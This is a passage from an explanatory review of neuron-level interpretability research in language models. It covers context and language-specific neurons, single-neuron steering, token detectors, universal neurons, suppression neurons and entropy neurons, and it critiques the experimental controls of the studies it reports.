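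The result depends heavily on the negative examples, as it did for expert units. A probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from random tokens may find a neuron that responds to people in general, while one trained to distinguish them from other people's names may find a neuron that responds to anything political.

### Compound words in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues looked in early layers for neurons that detect 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. They wanted neurons that activate on the whole compound but not on "social" or "security" in other pairs. They found many that seemed almost perfect, but in a larger collection of text, these neurons also activated on many different unrelated phrases.

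One neuron in the smallest model activated on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". When the researchers ran 10 billion tokens through the model, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would have labeled the neuron differently.

A model can still detect "social security" reliably by combining such neurons. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 on this phrase. Each also has activations of up to 1.5 on hundreds of other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their sum is 3 on "social security" and at most 1.5 on anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in Pythia-1B whose sum separated the phrase nearly perfectly from other text. They believe this was the first example of superposition among neurons found in a real language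 model.

Superposition works well for phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so phrases that share a neuron never occur at the same position. The combinations of neurons that detect these phrases respond to particular sequences of tokens, so they are closer to word detectors than to concept neurons.

### Context neurons

Gurnee and colleagues expected single neurons to be more likely to represent properties that hold across a whole passage, such as being in French. Such a property is useful at almost every token and can occur with many others, so sharing its neuron would cause more interference. They averaged each neuron's activations over passages in different languages, programming languages and types of document, then trained probes on the averages. They found what they call context neurons, mostly in the middle layers.

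One neuron activates on French text regardless of the words. Another, in layer 6 of Pythia-1B, activates on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use the same keyword. A neuron that detected only the word would activate in all of them. The Go neuron probably helps the model interpret tokens that mean different things in different contexts.

To test whether the model uses context neurons, the researchers set each one to zero at every token and measured the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss in other contexts barely changed, so the neurons are quite specific to their contexts.

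If the small model's loss on French was 3 before the change, an 8% increase means the typical probability of the right token fell by about a fifth. A 0.2% increase from a loss of 2 would lower that probability by only 0.4%. The small model has about 12,000 neurons and the large one about 524,000, so the large model probably has many other neurons that help it process French. Later studies therefore looked for sets of neurons for a whole language.

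The French neuron is an imperfect detector of French because it also activates on French names in text in other languages. Many of the neurons for programming languages are inactive on comments within code. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons probably have one meaning each, but note that this is very hard to prove, because a neuron could also respond to something too rare to appear in any reasonable sample of text.

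*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found neurons that depend on the surrounding text even in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It found them by approximating how a group of attention heads summarises the preceding text.

### When the label is too narrow or too broad

Two scores help show whether a label fits a neuron. Precision is the share of a probe's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it detects. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron represents something broader than the label, although a neuron with several unrelated meanings would give the same result. Low recall with high precision suggests that it represents something narrower.

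A neuron can score well as a detector of one concept and still respond more often to another. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in their full dataset. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score much.

They also found neurons that seemed to identify the names of athletes in particular sports. When they computed each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary, most turned out to respond to anything connected with the sport, and the supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

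Some features, such as particular programming languages, had a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Others seemed to split across several neurons as models grew. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A single-neuron probe for capital letters would then do worse in the larger model, even though that model's neurons are more specific.

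### Steering current models with one neuron

Several recent studies try to control a model by changing one neuron. In *TopK Language Models* (2025), adding a constant to a single unit made a model write more about work, and doing the same to another unit made it write more about energy. TopK models keep only the largest activations in some layers, so the result may not apply to ordinary models. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) also adds a constant to one MLP neuron, to control a model's investment bias.

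*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested a neuron that seems to represent the concept of a state capital. The researchers multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2 on questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. In most examples, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron can't be promoting a single word, because the right answer differs from state to state. But it could be promoting the names of capitals as a group, without representing the relation between a state and its capital.

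In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (November 2026) looked for one neuron in Qwen3.5-4B that controls something more abstract, how guarded a chat character is. They wrote one guarded and one eager reply to each of eight messages. To "Can we meet again soon?", the guarded reply began "Maybe next week" and the eager one "Yes, please!". They ranked the model's 294,912 MLP neurons by the difference in average activation between the two kinds of reply, multiplied by the length of the neuron's output vector. They then tried several candidates and chose neuron 7515 in layer 9.

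To steer the model, they added a constant to this neuron's activation at every token:

Δ*a* = *d* × *m* / |*v*|

Here |*v*| is the length of the neuron's output vector, *m* is the typical length of the residual stream after that layer, and *d* is the dose. At a dose of 0.3, the neuron adds a vector 30% as long as the typical residual stream. Dividing by |*v*| makes doses comparable between neurons, so the random neurons in the control were applied at equal strength. Three language models then rated each reply from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back), without being told which condition produced it. Each range in the table covers the three raters and, for the random neurons, all three neurons.

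| Condition | Average distance rating |
|---|---|
| No steering | 1.08 to 1.17 |
| Three random neurons in the same layer, dose 0.3 | 1.17 to 2.00 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.58 to 2.96 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.4 | 3.08 to 3.29 |

They also reversed the sign of the dose between messages to make the character alternate between cool and warm. Of 24 planned switches, 18 to 21 moved the replies in the intended direction, depending on the rater, and one or two moved them in the opposite direction. With a random neuron, 7 to 9 switches moved the replies as intended and 7 to 12 moved them the opposite way.

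The matched dose makes this a better control than most, and the final tests used new messages. But the researchers chose neuron 7515 partly for its effect on replies and did not select the random neurons that way. A fairer comparison would test an equal number of random neurons and keep the best. They also did not compare the method with telling the model to act guarded.

Some of what the raters scored as interpersonal distance may have been a general unwillingness to engage. When asked "what is 9 times 6", the steered character sometimes replied "Who cares about math". It gave the right answer in one of three trials at a dose of 0.3 and two of three at 0.4, compared with eight of nine for the random neurons. Coherence ratings also fell, from about 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5.

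Chawla and Dhiman also tried four single-neuron recipes from a public catalogue, and none produced the style they wanted. The "Partner" neuron inserted words such as "partner" without changing how the character related to the other person, as one would expect from a neuron that promotes a word rather than a concept. The "Secret obsession" neuron made the output repetitive and incoherent.

A large constant can push a neuron far outside its normal range. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) limits this problem by setting each selected neuron to the 1st or 99th percentile of its own values on a dataset. However, the model is asked to name a psychological category in a single token, so the neurons might affect only the label.

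*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) steered models towards chosen tasks and concepts using sets of 4 to 32 neurons spread across the layers, instead of single neurons. The method selects neurons only for their ability to produce the intended output, yet concepts that shared more neurons also tended to be closer in meaning. This is some evidence that neurons reflect meaning in the text a model generates as well as in the text it is given.

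## Language-specific neurons

A language-specific neuron is an MLP neuron that is active mainly on text in one language or a few related ones. Researchers study these neurons in sets of hundreds or thousands, since zeroing a single French neuron made little difference in a large model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found neurons that separated Arabic perfectly from other languages, but no single neuron that controlled the output language.

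### The entropy method

Most later studies use or adapt a method from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They ran several models on Wikipedia text in seven languages, with 100 million tokens per language. For each neuron, they measured the share of each language's tokens on which it was active. In a gated model, a neuron counts as active when its gate is positive, whatever the sign of the linear input. They normalised each neuron's shares to sum to one and computed the entropy, as in the studies of emotion neurons.

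A neuron was selected if its entropy was among the lowest 1% and it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in at least one language. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had a threshold of 51.5% of a language's tokens, which excluded rarely active neurons. Each selected neuron counted as specific to every language in which it passed the threshold.

The table works through the score for two invented neurons and three languages.

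| | French | Spanish | Chinese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, share of tokens | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.04 | |
| Neuron A, normalised | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Neuron B, share of tokens | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | |
| Neuron B, normalised | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 1.09 |

The maximum entropy for three languages is log 3, or about 1.10, so neuron B responds almost equally to all three. Neuron A is a good candidate for a French neuron.

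The score depends on which languages the researcher includes, as Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) note in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. A neuron that is equally active on French and Spanish and never on Chinese has an entropy of 0.69. If the researcher replaces Spanish with Japanese, the same neuron may score 0 and look perfectly specific to French. The method is also highly dependent on its cut-offs, according to *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025). *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tried keeping from 1% to 5% of neurons.

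### Switching the neurons off

When Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons for one language in LLaMA-2, perplexity rose mainly in that language. The main exceptions were similar languages. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, and zeroing either set affected both languages. The pattern was similar in four other model families.

They also had the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 answer open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the change in average rating from its normal level, which ranged from 2.86 for Japanese to 4.30 for Chinese.

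| Neurons zeroed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
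| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

Scores fell by an average of 1.4 points in the target language and 0.6 in the other languages. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered French and Spanish scores about as much as Vietnamese scores. The sets are therefore less specific in generated text than the perplexity results suggest.

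The random neurons are a weak control here because they are spread over the whole model and are usually less active, while the language neurons are concentrated in a few layers and are each active on more than half the tokens of some language. The sets for other languages are a better control, because the same procedure selected them and most are of similar size (about 5,000 to 6,200 neurons each). Compared with those sets, about 0.8 of the 1.4 points is specific to the target language.

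In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) reached a similar conclusion by selecting neurons according to the effect of intervening on them. Masking the neurons for English, Chinese or Vietnamese hurt performance most in that language, but also hurt it to some extent in the others. They describe the neurons as selective for a language but not exclusive to it.

### Where the neurons are

In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the second of 80 layers has about 7,000 language-specific neurons, layers 5 to 47 have around 100 each, and each of the last four has more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early neurons help convert each language into a shared representation and the late ones help turn it back into words. In support, they found that the model's representations of translations of the same text were most alike in the middle layers.

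The cluster in the early layers doesn't appear in every model. In their own counts for BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, the first 15 of 30 layers contain less than 1% of the language-specific neurons. In Mondal and colleagues' counts for Llama 3.1 8B, about two thirds are in the last eight of 32 layers and only about 2% are in the first four. The evidence is therefore more consistent for neurons that help produce a language than for neurons that help read it.

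A neuron could also help with the conversion without being specific to one language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) looked directly for neurons that move the residual stream between language-specific regions and a shared one. Some of these neurons were language-specific, but others were not, so an entropy score would miss those others.

### Changing the output language

LLaMA-2 sometimes replies in English to a question in another language. Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this by raising the neurons for the question's language to their average activation on that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 73% to 90% for French, and also rose for the other four languages. GPT-4's ratings of the answers improved slightly in every language except Vietnamese. In one example, the researchers zeroed the Spanish neurons and activated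 the Chinese ones, and LLaMA-2 answered a Spanish question in mostly fluent Chinese.

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) tested sufficiency more thoroughly by adapting the expert-unit method. They averaged each unit's value over a text and ranked the units by how well this average identified the target language. They selected the top 1,000 units and the bottom 1,000, whose values are reliably lower on the target language than on others. Their units include the outputs of attention layers as well as MLP neurons. They counted 1.36 million units in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while Tang and colleagues counted 352,000 neurons.

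During generation, the researchers fixed the selected units at their median values for the target language. Each model generated 100 texts per language from an empty prompt. The table shows the percentage of texts in the target language, averaged over six languages.

| Model | No change | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM, 564 million parameters | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
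| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

For Chinese in BLOOM, forcing the bottom units produced Chinese text 89% of the time, compared with 1% for the top units. A search only for units with high values on a language would miss the bottom units.

Forcing a model's language-specific units can make it write in a language without making it do the requested task. The researchers asked the models to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming one. When they forced the German units, Llama 2 wrote German 66% of the time, up from 0%, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 2.6 to 17.7. XGLM wrote German 38% of the time but did not translate the sentences, and often just wrote "Deutsch".

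The prompt still had more influence than the units in most cases. When the prompt named German, Llama 2 wrote German 96% of the time without any intervention and scored 32.8. Forcing the units for another language then changed the output language in at most 3% of cases. Forcing the German units lowered the score to 24.4, perhaps because fixing their values removed information the translation needed. In the one large exception, forcing the Chinese units on a prompt that asked for Japanese produced Chinese 96% of the time.

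Neither study compared these effects with those of forcing random neurons to equally unusual values. Random changes would be unlikely to produce fluent text in one chosen language, so this omission matters less than it does for ablation. A test of whether the neurons for a related language work equally well would still be useful.

### Language, script or common tokens

French and Chinese text differ in characters, common words and grammar, so a "Chinese neuron" could respond to any of these. When Tang and colleagues zeroed the Chinese neurons, the model answered a question written in Simplified Chinese with a mixture of English and Traditional Chinese characters. In that example, the model seems to have lost the simplified script more than the language.

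Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated script from language by converting text into the Latin alphabet. They applied the entropy method to the original and romanised versions of the same sentences and measured what share of the neurons selected for either version was selected for both. In Llama-3.2-1B, this overlap was typically below 0.3 for languages that don't use the Latin script. The overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero, so the Latin alphabet alone doesn't activate "English neurons".

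The split between ordinary and romanised Hindi persisted in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which could translate romanised text fairly well. It therefore seems not to arise only because models fail to recognise romanised Hindi, the rarer form. These models can evidently translate a language without using most of the neurons identified as specific to it.

The same researchers shuffled the words in each sentence, which destroys the grammar but keeps the vocabulary. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the overlap between the neurons for normal and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. Zeroing the Hindi neurons common to both versions multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 2.79, compared with 1.06 for matched random neurons. The neurons that matter for Hindi seem to respond mostly to its characters and tokens rather than to word order.

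Language-specific neurons must reflect more than script. French and Indonesian use the same alphabet, yet zeroing the French neurons lowered GPT-4's ratings of the output by 1.69 points in French and only 0.57 in Indonesian. The difference was much smaller for the Indonesian neurons, where zeroing lowered ratings by 1.32 points in Indonesian and 1.09 in French. The few neurons selected for both the original and romanised text may also encode more abstract information, since they were the best predictors of a language's family, syntax and sounds.

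### Missing English neurons

The entropy method finds few English neurons, only 836 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Tang and colleagues suspected that English needs fewer because it dominates the training data. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the method misses some English neurons because it ignores differences among negative values. If a neuron's gate output is close to zero on six languages and clearly negative on English, it distinguishes English well, but the entropy method counts it as inactive on all seven.

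The paper instead compares the full distributions of a neuron's values in each pair of languages. It measures the area the two distributions share, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never overlap. A neuron is language-specific if the languages fall into two groups with little overlap between the groups' distributions, and it is specific to the languages in the smaller group.

In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the English neurons found by the entropy method did no measurable damage. Ablating those found by the new method raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47, which multiplies perplexity by more than four. This ablation replaced each neuron's value with its average over the other languages. The new method also found that 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese were shared with at least one other language, so "language-specific" is a misleading name for most of them. Ablating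 just 232 neurons common to Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

### Whether the neurons help transfer between languages

Models usually do worse in languages with little training data. If a small set of neurons held a model's ability in Hindi, strengthening them might help it apply a skill learned in English to Hindi text. Mondal and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They trained the models on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) and to find the answer to a question in a passage (XQuAD). They then tested the models in other languages while fixing the target language's neurons at various values. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with neurons from the entropy method.

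| Task and language | No change | Average for the language | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI accuracy, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| XNLI accuracy, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| XNLI accuracy, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| XQuAD exact answers, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 32 |
| XQuAD exact answers, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 23 |
| XQuAD exact answers, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 33 |

Setting the neurons to their average value never improved XNLI accuracy by more than half a point, and it badly damaged question answering in Chinese. The researchers suggest that the neurons also carry information about the task, which a fixed value overwrites.

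Zeroing the neurons raised perplexity but hardly affected XNLI performance, possibly because XNLI only requires the model to choose a label, while XQuAD requires it to produce an answer in the language. Mondal and colleagues instead conclude that setting a neuron to zero may not really switch it off. Strictly speaking it does, but it may also move the neuron's activation outside its usual range, which is a general problem with zero ablation.

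They also trained the neurons instead of fixing their values. Whether they trained the English neurons, the target language's neurons or both, XNLI accuracy stayed within half a point of the original. Training ten random neurons per layer gave almost the same results in Llama 3.1, with 80.1% in Vietnamese, 74.8% in Hindi and 69.8% in Urdu.

This random control is fair, but the experiment had little chance of finding a benefit. All versions also trained the attention layers, which may have been enough to learn the task. The training examples were in English, on which Hindi neurons are mostly inactive, so training would barely have changed them. The study shows that training these neurons is not an easy way to improve transfer, but it doesn't rule out that training them on Hindi text would help. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*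 (2025) instead looks for neurons that languages share and uses them to choose a bridge language for a low-resource one.

### Selecting for both activity and effect

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) require a language neuron to affect the output as well as respond to the language. Their method, Neural FOXP2, aims to make Hindi or Spanish the default language of LLaMA-3 8B. It gives each candidate two scores:

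- Selectivity is the difference between its average activation on Hindi prompts and on English prompts with the same meaning, divided by a measure of how much the activations vary.
- Lift is the change in the probability of Hindi tokens, minus the change for English tokens, when the researchers slightly increase the candidate's activation. They measure it over the first three tokens the model writes.

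They set negative selectivity and lift scores to zero, then multiply the two. A candidate with selectivity 3 and no lift scores 0, while one with selectivity 0.5 and lift 0.2 scores 0.1. This excludes candidates that detect Hindi without promoting it, which the entropy method would keep.

These candidates are features in a dictionary that an SAE learned from the residual stream, not neurons in the sense used elsewhere, although the paper calls the selected ones "language neurons". Saha and colleagues chose features because they think single neurons mix too many functions to edit safely. As with other SAE features, changing one affects many activations at once and adds reconstruction error, so the results don't show that a small set of MLP neurons controls the language.

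The lift score may also favour script. The researchers identify Hindi tokens partly by script, so a feature that promotes Devanagari letters would score well whether or not it represents Hindi. They report that steering with the selected features improved translation, question answering, inference and summarisation in both languages. These results are better than those Mondal and colleagues obtained with neurons, but the two studies used different units, selection methods and interventions, so the comparison doesn't show which of these explains the improvement.

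## Neurons that detect tokens or adjust the next-word prediction

Researchers named most of the neurons described so far after a subject or task, such as a fact, an emotion or a language. They named others after a mechanical function, such as detecting one token or making the model less confident. These functions are often easier to verify because researchers can check them against the neuron's weights as well as its activations.

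### Dead neurons and token detectors

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of varied text and found that many neurons were "dead", meaning they never activated. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were dead. Dead neurons were concentrated in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

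"Dead" has an exact meaning here because OPT uses ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero. GELU and Swish rarely output exactly zero, so the OPT percentages don't carry over to models such as GPT-2 and Llama. Some neurons counted as dead may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. The OPT model with 350 million parameters had no dead neurons. Voita and colleagues link this to its use of layer normalisation after each attention and MLP layer rather than before.

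Some of the early neurons that did activate were token detectors. A neuron qualified if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it activated at least 95% of the time when those tokens appeared. The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its MLP neurons. No layer's detectors covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but different layers covered mostly different tokens, over 10,000 in total. The results for sequences of two and three tokens were similar.

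A token detector's output vector tends to promote words that could come next and suppress the token that activated it. For example, the "weather" detector promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". Over 80% of the detectors suppress their own tokens, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance. This makes sense because the residual stream starts out representing the current token and has to end up representing the next one. However, Voita and colleagues inferred the suppression from the weights and did not switch the detectors off, so they don't show how much the model depends on it.

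### Neurons that respond to position

Some OPT neurons respond to a token's position in the text. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron is active (the mutual information). They required a score above 0.05, which is lenient. A neuron active on one third of the tokens in the first half of every text and two thirds in the second half would score about 0.06, while one active on every token in the second half and none in the first would score 0.69.

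The clearest cases depend only on position. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off at regular intervals through the text. Their intervals are staggered so that together they cover every position. The larger models have no such oscillating neurons and seem to track absolute position less precisely.

These neurons are a problem for the view of MLP layers as key-value memories. Their input weights don't respond to any pattern in the text, and their output vectors don't seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens.

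### Universal neurons

If a neuron reflects something useful for predicting text, rather than an accident of training, a similar neuron should appear when researchers retrain the model from different random weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this on five versions of GPT-2. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly rotating the other version's layers, to measure how well neurons would match if single neurons were not special. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

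In GPT2-medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT2-small. These shares depend heavily on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found that lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the share in GPT2-small from 2.4% to 11.3%.

Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons with a single meaning. Gurnee and colleagues could interpret many of them. The most common type activates on one word or word fragment and is found mostly in the first two layers. Eighteen letters of the alphabet have their own universal neuron. Others respond to a comma in the previous token, to plurals, or to places in Canada.

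Nandan and colleagues followed universal neurons through training and found that over 80% were still universal at the next checkpoint. They also report that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. This would mean that GPT-2 can do without about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe, so the ablation is weak evidence until someone replicates it with equal numbers of universal and other neurons.

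### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by which logits their output vectors raise and lower:

- A prediction neuron raises the logits of a small set of related tokens and leaves most others alone. One raises numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years.
- A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
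- A partition neuron divides the whole vocabulary in two. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model onwards, but suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. The pattern was nearly the same in all five versions of GPT2-medium, and similar in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

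Suppression neurons are much more active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years is often active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and correct for overconfidence in earlier layers. A researcher who looked only at the text that activates such a neuron could easily mistake it for one that predicts years.

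The same study found neurons that control attention heads. Many heads attend to the first token of a text when their function isn't needed, which makes their output very small. Removing one layer 4 neuron's input to a layer 5 head reduced the head's attention to the first token and made its output larger.

Suppression seems to happen at different depths in models with gated neurons than in GPT-2 and OPT. In GPT-2, neurons whose output vectors oppose their input weights are mostly in early layers, and OPT's token detectors are also early. Gerstner and Schütze found the reverse in gated models. In Llama-3.2-3B, up to half the neurons in layers 7 to 11 write clearly along a direction they read, and most of these reinforce that direction.

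Gerstner and Schütze also describe a use of gating they call double checking. A neuron's gate weights and linear input weights can be perpendicular and still detect the same thing. If the gate weights are (1, 0) and the input weights are (0, 1), a token vector of (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both. Requiring both similarities to be positive makes the neuron more selective than it would be with either requirement alone. One neuron in OLMo-7B works this way to promote "well", for example after "Oh". They relied on weights and sample text, and left ablation to future work.

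### The " an" neuron

Miller and Neo (2023), in *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, asked how a model predicts "a" or "an" before it has generated the word that follows. They gave GPT-2 Large a prompt about picking a pear from a pear tree and then climbing an apple tree and picking something. The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", " a" became more likely than " an".

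They then ran the lemon prompt again and patched in activations from the apple prompt, one neuron at a time, in layer 31. They measured the share of the original difference that each patch restored:

recovery = (patched − lemon) / (apple − lemon)

Each term is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". Patching neuron 892 alone gave 50% recovery and patching the whole MLP layer gave 49%, so the layer's other neurons made no net contribution to the choice between " an" and " a".

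This result comes from one pair of prompts, which the researchers also used to find the neuron, but a larger test supports it. On about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model became more likely to choose " an" as the neuron's activation rose, and always chose it at the highest activations. The neuron's output vector also has a much larger dot product with the vector for " an" than with the vectors for most other tokens.

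The neuron therefore promotes " an", but other components supply the other half of the difference, and earlier layers have to predict that "apple" is coming. Patching suggests that attention in layer 26 brings in the information about the apple.

Few neurons are so closely tied to one token. Miller and Neo expected a neuron in layer 28 to predict " though", but it also promotes " however". They had more success with pairs in which the neuron and token were each other's best match. In the five clearest pairs, the neuron's activation strongly tracked how often the model predicted the token.

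### Entropy neurons

An entropy neuron changes the entropy of the model's predictions, making them more or less confident, without favouring any particular token. Gurnee and colleagues noticed such a neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium. It had some of the largest weights in the model, but its output vector had almost no direct effect on the logits. This was odd because training penalised large weights, so the neuron's weights should have shrunk if it did nothing.

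Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how entropy neurons work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. An entropy neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream, in a direction that barely overlaps with the token vectors. This makes the stream larger, so the last normalisation step (the rescaling that also causes some self-repair) divides everything by a larger number, and all the logits move closer together.

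Suppose the residual stream has five entries, *x* = (4, 2, 0, 0, 0), and the vocabulary has three tokens:

- "cat", with the vector (3, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- "dog", with the vector (0, 3, 0, 0, 0)
- "fish", with the vector (0, 0, 3, 0, 0)

Each of these vectors is zero in its last two entries. Llama's normalisation divides the stream by its root mean square, which is √((16 + 4) / 5) = 2. This gives a stream of (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) and logits of 6, 3 and 0.

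Now suppose an entropy neuron adds (0, 0, 0, 0, 5). The root mean square rises to √((16 + 4 + 25) / 5) = 3, and the logits fall to 4, 2 and 0. The table shows the effect on each token's probability and on the loss if that token is correct.

| Token | Probability without neuron | Probability with neuron | Loss without neuron | Loss with neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 95.0% | 86.7% | 0.05 | 0.14 |
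| dog | 4.7% | 11.7% | 3.05 | 2.14 |
| fish | 0.2% | 1.6% | 6.05 | 4.14 |

The ranking stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.21 to 0.44. The neuron raises the loss by 0.09 when "cat" is correct and lowers it by 1.91 when "fish" is correct, so it reduces the penalty for a confident wrong prediction.

Stolfo and colleagues found that real models have directions like the last two entries. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in it have almost no effect on the logits. The six entropy neurons they studied write almost entirely into these directions.

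They then measured each neuron's effect on the loss in two ways. The total effect is the change in loss when they replace the neuron's activation with its average. The direct effect is the change when they also hold the normalisation's divisor fixed. In the example above, the direct effect would be zero. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two effects were about equal, while for entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller. This is strong evidence for the mechanism. It also shows that someone who looks only at the tokens a neuron promotes can miss an important neuron, even in the last layer.

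Entropy neurons also appeared in other model families, including the gated models LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so this explanation is incomplete for some models.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by removing it. They replaced the divisor in GPT-2's normalisation layers with a constant, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model to recover. Replacing the activations of the three top entropy neurons with their averages raised the loss in the original GPT2-medium but had no effect in the modified model. Fine-tuning alone weakened these neurons but did not eliminate their effect. The modified model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Baroni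 and colleagues suspect that losing the entropy neurons explains only part of the overconfidence.

### Repeated text and conflicting information

Models are usually very confident when a passage repeats, because attention heads called induction heads copy what came next the first time. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. When they kept one entropy neuron's activation during the copy from rising above its average over the first 100 tokens, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. Disabling induction heads made the neuron much less active. The neuron therefore seems to limit the model's confidence during copying.

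In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) asked whether entropy neurons also affect which answer a model gives. They used prompts like "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", where the model can either copy "Italy" or recall "France". They replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average and compared the results with those for 100 random sets of neurons of the same size.

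In Phi-1.5, ablating 12 entropy neurons switched 0.4% of the recalled answers to the copied one, compared with 0.2% for random sets of neurons. Among answers that were neither recalled nor copied, 2.5% switched to the copied one, compared with 0.3% for random sets. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of such answers switched. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. The effect is small, though distinguishable from chance in several models, and was less clear in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B.

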